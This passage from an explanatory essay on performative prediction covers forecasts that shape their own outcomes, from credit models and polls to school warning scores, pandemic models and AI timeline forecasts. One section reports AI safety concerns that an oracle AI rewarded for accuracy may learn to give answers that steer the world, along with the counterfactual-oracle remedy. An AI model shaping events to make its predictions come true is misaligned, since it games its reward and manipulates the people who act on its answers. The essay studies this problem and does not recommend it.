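So the forecaster always picks a number around which his past errors cancel out. After enough rounds he can stop learning and, for each new person, use the rule from a randomly chosen past round. Perdomo proved that the forecaster's remaining error on the tests shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as much data halves it. Learning about people who react to the forecasts takes about as much data as learning about people who don't.

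Passing the tests may mean less than it seems to. In the earlier turnout example, 60 per cent of people vote if the published forecast is below 50, and 40 per cent vote otherwise. Forecasts below 50 are always too low and the others are always too high, so the forecaster's predictions gather near 50, where his errors cancel out. In the simplest case he alternates between 49.9 and 50.

| Forecast | Turnout | Error |
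|---|---|---|
| 49.9 | 60 | +10.1 |
| 50 | 40 | −10 |

He is right on average. He also passes any test in which the weight changes gradually with the forecast, because 49.9 and 50 then get almost the same weight and the errors still cancel. But he fails a test that counts only the forecasts below 50, since turnout was 60 every time he made one. A reader who notices this can predict turnout exactly from the forecast, while the forecaster is always ten points off.

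*From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) had already extended Vovk's approach to tests with sudden jumps by having the forecaster randomise. This does not help him here, because randomising only keeps his critics from knowing his next forecast in advance, and the voters react after they have seen it. Whatever he publishes will be wrong by at least ten points, too low if it is below 50 and too high otherwise.

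Perdomo himself warns that such forecasts can be worthless. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point less likely when it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a slightly higher number passes every gradual test. The event happens half the time, but the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Their expected squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0 per cent would have given the event a 1 per cent chance and an error of 0.01.

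Saying "50 per cent" every time is reasonable for a coin toss, but here the forecaster caused the uncertainty that he accurately reports. Perdomo concludes that when the world reacts to forecasts, a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as describe them.

### Learning from real reactions

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real use. To record one, an institution would have to try many different models on real people and track what happened after each. That would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it still wouldn't show how people would respond to models the institution hadn't tried. Most researchers therefore take real data, such as credit records, and add an invented rule for how people respond. Their experiments can illustrate the theorems, but they can't show whether real people react weakly enough for the theorems to apply.

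Each round of retraining also takes as long as people take to react. Drivers adapt to a navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn what improves their score under a new model, and the bank needs more years to see who defaults. Ten rounds might take several decades.

Slow reactions can sometimes help, however. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which only part of the population responds in each round. Suppose that half the banking app's customers respond each month, with ε = −1.2. If the average balance starts at $50, the forecasts are $50, $20, $23 and $22.70, the same as when the developers moved halfway.

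Companies often try a model on a few people before they release it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) asked how much such a trial can reveal if people react to the predictions both during the trial and after the release. They imagine a company that tests a route-planning app in San Francisco before releasing it throughout the Bay Area. In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The trial then makes the app look far more accurate than it will be after the release.

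Rodemann and colleagues proved an upper limit on how misleading a trial can be. The limit rises with the share of people in the trial whose data changed in response to the model, so the more a model changes people, the less its developers can learn from them about everyone else. This is awkward for an employment office, for example, because it uses predictions to change what happens to people.

They illustrated it with the records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012, treating changes in the records as if they were reactions to a model that assigned people to training. Within 14 days, 1,816 people (3 per cent) had at least one changed entry. With 95 per cent confidence, the model's average loss in the whole population would exceed its loss on these records by at most about 0.3. Someone who always says "50 per cent" has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale, so a model could do very well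 in the trial and be much closer to guesswork afterwards without exceeding that limit. Nearly all of the 0.3 came from the 3 per cent whose records changed, and only 0.01 from the sample size. The real difference may be much smaller than 0.3.

They advise keeping the model trained on the original data and using the later data only to estimate how strongly the population will react. Perdomo and colleagues had recommended retraining, but they assumed that the developer draws new people each time from a population that has already reacted. A developer who keeps retraining on the same trial group learns more and more about how that group responds to being in a trial.

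### Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy

Suppose the newspaper pays its theatre critic according to the accuracy of his forecasts, and he tries out different ones. When he forecasts a 50 per cent chance of survival for new theatres, his average squared error is 0.25. At 60 per cent it is 0.248, and at 70 per cent 0.242. He keeps raising his forecast until he says that every new theatre is certain to survive. He may never have thought about influencing anybody. A colleague who only matched her forecasts to the previous year's survival rates would drift to 50 per cent, because she takes those rates as given.

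The temptation remains even when people react less strongly. In a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, an event forecast with probability p has a chance of 0.45 + 0.3p. The honest forecast is about 64 per cent. The forecast with the lowest expected error is 75 per cent, although the event then has a chance of only 67.5 per cent. Exaggerating makes the event slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the 7.5-point gap adds to it.

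A theatre that survives because of an exaggerated forecast may not bother anyone, but the stakes are higher in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives two examples. Some hospitals use models to predict which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after they go home, and staff follow up with those at high risk. If the follow-up keeps a patient out of hospital, a useful warning looks like a mistake. Other models predict which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a poor forecast and the patient then dies, a harmful prediction looks correct.

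Suppose that a patient's chance of dying is 0.25 + 0.6p, where p is the forecast that the doctors see. If the forecast is 0, 25 per cent of patients die and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecast is 1, 85 per cent die and the error is only 0.15. Developers who chose the most accurate model would therefore choose one that forecasts certain death.

Forecasters could change the loss function so that it penalises deaths as well as errors, and Perdomo notes that a loss can include such goals. But somebody then has to decide which outcomes to favour, and doctors can no longer treat the prediction as the model's best estimate of what will happen. Fybish and Susnjak cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds both of the usual attitudes to a forecast's influence unsatisfactory. Forecasters who welcome that influence and use it for good ends may lose credibility because their values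 shape the forecast. If they try to correct for it instead, they may lose the good it could do.

Writers on AI safety worry about the same incentive in much more capable systems. They call an AI that only answers questions an *oracle*. People act on an oracle's answers, so if its training rewards accuracy, it may learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. This is a risk even though an oracle seems safer than an AI that acts in the world. Abram Demski illustrated the problem in a 2019 story about a company with a prediction machine. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised it for language models, which may have to predict a future that their own output has influenced.

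In 2017 Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*. On a small, random share of occasions, nobody sees the answer until the outcome is known, and the system earns a reward only on those occasions. An unread answer cannot influence the outcome, so the system gains nothing by trying to steer events. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

Suppose that 35 per cent of new theatres survive when the newspaper publishes no forecast. A counterfactual oracle's best answer is then 35 per cent, however much influence it might have had. When the newspaper publishes this answer, the theatre's chance of survival rises to 41 per cent, so the forecast is six points too low. But the oracle has no reason to push its forecast towards 0 or 100.

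The oracle gives a private prediction, even though people usually read it. If wheat growers expected a price of $10, the oracle would forecast $4, and once they had read the forecast the price would be $7. The remedy suits questions about what will happen if nobody does anything, such as whether an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth. It doesn't help a forecaster who needs a number that stays correct after publication.

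People must also not see the unread answers anywhere else. If a second system with the same training publishes the same forecast, people react to that one, and the reward again depends on how the answer changes their behavior. Withholding answers also deprives some people of information. A hospital that hid one forecast in a hundred would treat those patients without the forecasts that doctors get for everyone else.

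## How can anyone tell whether a published forecast changed the outcome?

Suppose the economist publishes a forecast that wheat will sell for $4, and the price comes out at $7. Perhaps growers read the forecast and planted less, so it defeated itself. Or perhaps a drought ruined part of the crop and the price would have been $7 anyway. A forecast that comes true is just as ambiguous, since it may have been right all along or may have fulfilled itself. To tell which happened, we would need to know the price both with and without the forecast, but each harvest happens only once. Researchers therefore have to estimate what the price would have been without the forecast, usually by studying similar people who did not hear it.

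### What a successful prediction proves

Kopec uses the *likelihood ratio* to judge whether the failure of Smith's bank supports the theory of the economist who predicted it. This ratio is the probability of an observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. The observation supports the theory if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is no evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1. If publishing the forecast was certain to ruin the bank, the bank would have failed whether or not the theory was true. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence for or against the theory.

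Where chance plays a part, the answer depends on how people react. In Kopec's example, three voters, here called Ann, Bob and Carol, choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst believes that Ann will vote for X, and therefore predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, all three voters toss coins. X then has a 75 per cent chance of winning if Ann votes for X and a 25 per cent chance if she votes for Y, so a win for X is three times as likely if the analyst is right about Ann. Someone who thought the analyst's belief about Ann was 50 per cent likely to be true should raise that to 75 per cent if X wins.

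| What the voters do | X's chance if Ann votes for X | X's chance if Ann votes for Y | Ratio | Belief about Ann after X wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They hear nothing and toss coins | 75% | 25% | 3 | 75% |
| They hear the prediction, and Bob decides to vote for X | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| They hear it, Ann votes first, and the others back X only if she hasn't | 75% | 100% | 3/4 | 43% |
| They hear it, Ann votes first, and the others back X only if she has | 100% | 25% | 4 | 80% |

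(In the last two rows, Bob and Carol toss coins if they have no reason to back X.) Announcing the prediction makes X more likely to win in every case. But X's victory can be weaker or stronger evidence for the analyst's belief than if the prediction had stayed private, or it can be evidence against that belief.

Kopec admits that these voters are highly unrealistic. An analyst who knew exactly how they would react could use the correct ratio and learn something from the result. She would go wrong if she announced her prediction, saw X win, and still used the ratio of 3 that applied before the announcement. Social scientists seldom know how people will react, so a theory's private predictions are usually a safer test of it than its public ones.

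### Comparing predictions before and after people believe them

Harel's definition compares a theory's record before people believed it with its record afterwards, and this comparison can also serve as what he calls a "sanity check" against false alarms. If the economist's forecasts were already wrong in the years when he kept them private, he can hardly blame the growers' reactions for his latest failure. If they were right until growers began to believe them, his suspicion that they are defeating themselves gains some support. A researcher can make this comparison with real records, even years later, instead of speculating about what would have happened otherwise.

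Comparing dates is better for ruling out a forecast's suspected effect than for confirming it. Harel's definition also requires that the growers' reaction was enough to make the forecast false, and dates cannot establish that, because a drought may have arrived in the year of publication. Similarly, Chicago's option prices began to fit the Black–Scholes formula after its publication, but the options exchange had opened in the year the formula was published.

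Luck can also produce the pattern. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each toss a coin every year to predict whether the price of wheat will rise or fall. After five years, about 31 of them will have been right every time. Newspapers report on these 31, growers start to believe them, and about half of the 31 are wrong the following year. They seem to have become less accurate because growers believed them, although the growers' reactions didn't cause the errors. A researcher can avoid this mistake by studying all 1,000 forecasters instead of only the famous ones.

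A comparison group helps separate a forecast's effect from a drought's. Suppose wheat sold for $4 in two valleys last year. This year, growers in the eastern valley read a forecast, and the price there rises to $7. Growers in the western valley see no forecast, but dry weather in both valleys raises the western price to $5. If the weather would have added $1 in the east too, the forecast accounts for the other $2. Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It fails if prices in the two valleys would have diverged anyway, for example because the eastern soil dries out faster.

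### Telling some people and not others

The most reliable way to create a comparison group is to choose at random who hears the forecast, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. The Hong Kong march experiment used this method, and pollsters can too.

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they were to vote for each of three policies: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and paying for election campaigns with public money. After some unrelated questions, they gave each person a random number between 20 and 80 for each policy and said it was the percentage of Americans who supported that policy, based on an average of polls. Then they asked about the policies again.

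Raising the number from 20 to 80 raised people's own support by about 8 points on average. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, an issue on which many people had no firm opinion and the parties were not neatly divided. The estimates for Afghanistan (6 points) and campaign funding (3.5 points) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In another version of the paper, the researchers reported that telling people a policy's probability of passing did not affect their attitudes.

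Rothschild and Malhotra concluded that polls can set off a cascade, in which rising support attracts still more support. Their average estimate implies that the cascade is small, with each extra point in a poll adding about 0.14 points to actual support. At that rate, if a poll overstates support by 10 points and everybody reads it, support would rise by about 1.4 points. The next poll, if accurate, would include that increase and add another 0.2, and the total would level off at about 1.6 points. For a runaway effect, each point in the poll would have to add at least a full point of support.

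LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes an experiment that looked for such runaway effects and found none. People who saw a poll gave much the same opinions as people who did not. On vaccination, people who changed their beliefs about what others thought after seeing the poll also tended to move towards the majority. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would change those beliefs, so these people may have been more open to persuasion to begin with.

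*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) compared election forecasts presented as a share of the vote with forecasts presented as a probability of winning. A candidate with 52 per cent of the expected vote may have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and people who saw the probability were more certain about who would win. In a game where voting cost participants money, fewer of them voted as the probabilities became more lopsided, but changes in the expected vote share had no clear effect. This is compatible with Rothschild and Malhotra's result, because a person can keep the same opinion and still decide that voting is a waste of time.

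These experiments measure how individuals react to a forecast, which may be only part of its effect on an election. Donors and volunteers read forecasts too, and if they desert a candidate who seems certain to lose, the campaign changes for every voter, including those who never saw the forecast. People who heard the forecast may also tell people who did not, which makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the effect. Researchers can reduce both problems by randomly choosing whole towns to receive the forecast, but then they need many towns, and a town's campaign may still depend on donors who live elsewhere.

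### Changing the order of search results

When a search engine puts a link at the top of a page, it is partly predicting that people will want that link. People often click on whatever comes first, so the prediction can fulfil itself. If the company then treats the clicks as evidence that its ranking was right, it has the same problem as the bank that retrains its model on defaults it helped to cause.

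Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced the term *performative power* for a company's ability to change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the idea to Narayanan and Kalyanam's earlier analysis of search advertisements. On average, people clicked on an advertisement in the second position 2.3 per cent of the time. Moving it to the first position added about half a percentage point, an increase of 21 per cent. The search company therefore has at least that much power over clicks, and possibly more, because it can do more than swap two advertisements.

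Narayanan and Kalyanam had to infer this from records of advertisements that had already run. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, instead ran an experiment with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for the people who installed it, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. Because the order was random, a difference in clicks between two arrangements could not be due to one link being more useful than another. The experiment also didn't need the search company's cooperation, which matters when investigating the company.

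Their example was the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own price-comparison service. The harm to a rival service depends on what share of its clicks from Google it loses when Google moves it down the page, and on what share of its traffic comes from Google. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that the company's power is large only if both shares are large. If a lower position halves the clicks from Google, a site that gets 60 per cent of its visitors from Google loses 30 per cent of its visitors, while a site that gets 10 per cent from Google loses 5 per cent.

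Such an experiment measures how people respond within days or weeks, so it cannot show whether they would eventually learn to distrust the top result, or whether shops would close after a year of low traffic. People who install a researcher's browser extension may also use search engines differently from everyone else.

### Accidents of timing

It would be unethical to give half a country false exit polls on election day, but voting schedules sometimes create a similar experiment by accident. In France's overseas territories in the Americas and the Pacific, polling stations stayed open after those on the mainland had closed, so people there could learn from exit polls who had won before casting their own votes. A reform later moved voting in these territories to the day before the mainland vote.

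In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Rebecca Morton and colleagues used this reform to estimate the effect of the exit polls. They found that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

The effect is much larger than most laboratory results, and it comes from real elections. But an exit poll after the mainland has voted leaves little doubt about who won. An ordinary poll a week earlier leaves much more doubt, so its effect on turnout is probably smaller. The reform also changed the day of voting as well as what voters knew, so part of the 11 points could reflect a preference for voting on Saturday.

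### Warning scores in schools

Wisconsin's education department introduced a system in 2012 that predicts whether each middle-school pupil will graduate from high school on time. Schools are supposed to look first at pupils whom the system labels high risk. The department hopes that schools will help these pupils graduate on time and so prove the label wrong.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high risk. These figures show that the system sorted pupils well, but not whether the labels helped anyone. The high-risk pupils might have graduated at the same rate or a lower one if schools had given them no help.

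To find out, the researchers used the cutoff that the system applies to turn a continuous score into a label. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to a pupil's predicted chance of graduating and labels the pupil high-risk if the total is below 0.785. Pupils with totals of 0.784 and 0.786 are almost identical, but only the first gets the label. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely reason. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity design*.

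| Change of label at the cut-off | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, and 4.8 points would be a valuable improvement. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The state had records on more than 200,000 pupils, but only a few thousand were close enough to a cut-off to be useful.

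The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, probably mostly because of ordinary error. Among white pupils whose real graduation rate was 80 per cent, for example, the average score was only about 0.35. Scores would also be too low if warnings prompted help that worked, so an official could mistake the gap for evidence of success. But a gap of 45 points is far larger than any effect that the cut-off comparison makes plausible.

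The comparison also estimates the warning system's effect only for pupils near the cut-off. Pupils with the lowest scores may be harder or easier to help. And if a counsellor takes an hour from a pupil just above the cut-off and gives it to one just below, the measured benefit includes both the first pupil's loss and the second pupil's gain, even though schools as a whole might have gained nothing.

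Randomising schools avoids this, because it compares all pupils in schools that have a warning system with all pupils in schools that don't. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial of 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, in which about half the schools adopted such a system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent in those schools than in the others, but suspensions and low grades did not change. A year was too short to see whether more pupils graduated, and the schools had trouble putting the systems into practice.

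Wisconsin's records cannot explain the weak result, because nobody systematically recorded what schools did after seeing the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Perhaps schools ignored the labels, or acted on them and the help didn't work. Help may also have raised some pupils' chances while the label lowered others', in which case the cut-off comparison would show only the net effect. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, who feared that labelling children high risk denied them a chance.

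### How much do teachers' expectations matter?

Since 1968, when Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, psychologists have been arguing about the harm that Perry feared. Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress, but they had actually chosen these pupils, about one in five, at random. A year later, the IQ scores of the 65 chosen pupils had risen by 12.2 points on average, and those of the 255 others by 8.4.

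Because the researchers invented the forecast, it could come true only by influencing the pupils, which makes this design unusually good at separating influence from accuracy. But nearly all of the 3.8-point difference came from the two youngest grades, where the gaps were about 15 and 10 points. Critics such as the psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that the test was unreliable for children that young. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) later combined 18 similar experiments and found that the effect mostly disappeared if teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before hearing the false forecast, apparently because teachers who already knew a child did not believe it.

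Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. They concluded that the effect is real but usually small: when a teacher's expectations are one standard deviation higher, a pupil's results rise by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. That is 1.5 to 3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. The effect also seemed more likely to fade over time than to build up, although it may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. Teachers' expectations predict results mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately.

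In Merton's story about schools, low expectations produced poor results, but officials also cut the schools' funding. Few experiments have tested this combination, because researchers cannot ethically cut a school's funding. The small effects found in experiments come from changing only what teachers believe.

### The pandemic forecasts of 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published a forecast that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any precautions. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. By the end of August, the official count of Covid-19 deaths in the United Kingdom was just over 41,000.

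Like the famine warnings of the twentieth century, the figure of 510,000 was a conditional forecast. It assumed that people would take no precautions, but people did take them, so the forecast was never tested. The difference between the forecast and the outcome therefore proves neither that the model was wrong, as some critics claimed, nor that the warning worked, as some defenders claimed.

In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), Philippe van Basshuysen, Lucie White and colleagues argue that the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They think such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but that the model can still succeed in another sense if it helps to change the epidemic's course. Measuring that success requires answering several disputed questions.

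- Would the government have acted anyway? Italy had ordered a national lockdown a week before the forecast appeared, and France did so the day after it, so Britain might have followed within days. The epidemic was doubling so fast that days mattered. Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that June that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the deaths. By the same reasoning, if his team's forecast brought the lockdown forward by a week, it saved tens of thousands of lives, and if it changed nothing, it saved none.
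- How much did the lockdowns themselves do? Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that restrictions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early May. But their model attributed the fall in transmission to the restrictions, and so gave them credit for precautions that people took on their own. The statistician Simon Wood argued that British infections had probably begun to fall before the full lockdown.
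- Why did people change their behaviour on their own? Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries between areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60 per cent in all, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. This does not mean that forecasts had little influence, because people may have stayed at home after reading them.

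A comparison group that hadn't heard the forecast would settle much of this, but there was none, because the forecast was in the news around the world within a day. We can learn something about the effect of restrictions by comparing Britain with Sweden, which imposed much lighter ones, but little about the effect of the forecast, because Swedes could read it as easily as the British.

### How to make the effect measurable

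A forecaster who waits until after the event will usually be stuck with the kind of evidence that exists for the pandemic. Planning ahead gives him a much better chance of an answer:

1. Write down two forecasts before publishing, one for what will happen if nobody hears and one for what will happen if people do. Give a dated copy of the private one to someone who will keep it secret. In the wheat market these would be $4 and $6, and a price near $6 would then support the economist's account of how growers react.
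2. State the conditions. "510,000 deaths if nobody takes precautions" is a different claim from "510,000 deaths", and readers should be able to tell later whether the condition held.
3. Decide by lot who hears first. If everyone must eventually have the forecast, release it to randomly chosen towns a few weeks before the rest, and measure the difference in between. Choose whole towns or markets that have little contact, so that news and its effects do not spill over.
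4. If there is a cut-off, keep the exact scores as well as the labels. Without them nobody can compare the people just above and just below the line.
5. Work out how many people the comparison needs. If the true effect of Wisconsin's high-risk label is 4.8 points, researchers would need about 7,700 pupils near the cut-off, four times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out zero.
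6. Record who saw the forecast, whether they believed it, and what they did next. A null result means little if nobody knows whether the forecast reached anyone.
7. Choose the outcome and the date for measuring it in advance, and publish the result even if the forecast turns out to have changed nothing.

When a forecast is a warning, delaying it at random may harm people in the towns that hear last. A forecaster who expects a flood should tell everyone at once, even though he may then never know how many people his warning saved.

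## What happens to forecasts about AI once they are published?

The people who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence can read forecasts of its progress and then speed that progress up or slow it down. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Companies that take the date seriously may hurry to get there before their rivals, and governments that do may try to hold the companies back.

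### From the forecaster to the people who act

People sometimes hear a different date from the one a forecaster meant. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. But the title of their scenario, *AI 2027*, gave only the earlier year, and in November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline" and now forecast superintelligence for 2034.

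Credibility is also less clear-cut than it was for the wheat growers. The Independent quoted the neuroscientist Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", and the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez, who disagreed with its dates but thought it started important discussions. People can respond to the forecast without believing its date. An official who doubts 2027 may decide that 2035 is still soon enough to require a law, and an investor who doubts it may buy shares because he thinks other investors believe the date.

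A good record makes a forecaster more credible. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress, as did the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But those leaders also decide how much their companies spend on making their forecasts come true, so some of their accuracy may come from their influence, as in Henshel's prestige loop.

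*Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports Kokotajlo's claim that AI company leaders fear a rival who reaches AGI first could become a dictator. A leader with this fear will hurry if he expects the others to hurry, much as a depositor joins a bank run because he expects others to withdraw their money.

News of faster AI progress can attract investors and also worry regulators and safety researchers. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the biggest such sale ever.

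### Hurry and caution in an invented example

Suppose the public expects AI that can do any office job to arrive in 2040, but it would arrive in 2034 if nobody published a forecast. Publishing an earlier date than 2040 brings in more money and makes companies hurry, so the AI arrives three months sooner for each year the forecast falls before 2040. If P is the published date, the arrival date is R(P) = 2034 − (2040 − P)/4. If people instead respond with equally strong caution, each year delays arrival by three months, and R(P) = 2034 + (2040 − P)/4.

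| Published date | Arrival if people hurry | Arrival if people become cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030.75 | 2037.25 |
| 2032 | **2032** | 2036 |
| 2034 | 2032.5 | 2035.5 |
| 2035.2 | 2032.8 | **2035.2** |
| 2040 | 2034 | 2034 |

The correct private prediction, 2034, becomes wrong by a year and a half once it is published, whether people respond by hurrying or by becoming cautious. The self-consistent date, which stays correct after publication, is 2032 if they hurry and about 2035 if they become cautious, so the forecaster must know which way people will react as well as how strongly. Unlike the developers of the banking app, the forecaster can't learn this by trial and error, because this kind of AI arrives only once.

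Confusing a forecaster's median with his most likely year can also change when companies finish. If his median is 2030 but newspapers print his most likely year, 2027, companies that hurry in response will finish nine months earlier than he calculated.

In practice, people probably respond to a forecast with both hurry and caution. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel out, and the AI arrives in 2034 whatever date the forecaster publishes. His private prediction of 2034 then stays correct when he publishes it, although it may have led companies to spend far more money and governments to pass several laws.

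Governments may also respond abruptly. Suppose the AI would arrive in 2029 without a pause, and governments impose a ten-year pause if the published date is earlier than 2035. Any forecast earlier than 2035 then leads to arrival in 2039, and any forecast of 2035 or later leads to arrival in 2029, so no single date can come true. The forecaster can still be right by saying "2029 without a pause, 2039 with one", just as the physicist could say that the asteroid would hit unless somebody deflected it.

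These reactions may matter less than disagreements about the technology. In the first example, the self-consistent date differs by about three years depending on whether people respond with hurry or caution. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter in a leading forecasting model could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. But a reaction such as an international agreement to delay AI by ten years would have a large effect.

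### What forecasters assume about the response

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was accuracy and that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the scenario would not happen. But their intentions do not determine how readers respond. SE Gyges, a critic, argued that many of the scenario's assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if true, and that such stories make good pitches to investors.

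They also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. If that conversation led governments to prevent the disaster in the scenario, the prediction would be wrong because the warning had worked, as with Jonah's prophecy to Nineveh.

By August 2026 the group had changed how it described its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they would now forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. They admitted that they had been unclear about this. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some members had been assuming there would be none. The group thought a conditional forecast was more informative than trying to guess how likely various slowdowns were.

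This condition rules out caution, but a forecast may still speed up AI development. How fast AI can develop depends partly on how many chips companies buy, and investors are more willing to pay for chips if they expect AI soon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead noted that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than when the group last updated its model's data, in December. In the invented example, a forecaster who rules out caution and publishes a forecast of 2034 is still wrong, because the AI arrives in mid-2032.

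The group also uses the leading AI company's revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI will automate coding. Customers who have read that AI will soon transform their industry may buy it earlier, which would raise revenue and bring the forecast date forward again. The group gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. These avoid this problem but rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate the speedup.

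METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, records past results. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. It becomes a forecast when someone extends the trend into the future. Doing so assumes that investment and government restraint will continue at about the same level as before, so the forecast carries forward whatever effect earlier forecasts had on investors and officials, which the chart does not show separately.

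People also disagree about what the line measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extending the line greatly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks. He found that the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

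Metaculus, a website where members forecast events and see the group's combined estimate, usually asks when something will happen, so a member who expects governments to delay AI should choose a later date. Surveys such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also generally leave respondents to account for such delays themselves. Two people may therefore agree that AI would arrive in 2028 without a slowdown but give different answers because one expects a five-year pause. A reader who sees only the combined date cannot tell how much of it comes from views about the technology and how much from views about politics.

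### Forecasts, targets and plans

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has called the date an internal goal and said the company may miss it.

If progress is slower than expected, a forecaster should move the predicted date, while a company with a target may keep its date and assign more people and chips to the project. As with a central bank's interest-rate forecast, readers have to work out whether the company is predicting or promising. But the company has much less control over the outcome than the bank does, because it cannot decide when a research problem will be solved.

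Competitors may treat an AI company's target date as a forecast and hurry to beat it. The target can therefore speed up the whole industry, even if the company that set it misses it.

A plan can also look like a forecast. Kokotajlo's group has published *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Sözcü, it proposes global rules to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The date in the title is the plan's target, so the 13-year gap between it and *AI 2027* does not mean that the group now expects AI 13 years later. If superintelligence arrived in 2040 because governments had adopted these rules, the plan would have succeeded, but the earlier forecast of what would happen without them would remain untested.

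### Has any forecast moved events?

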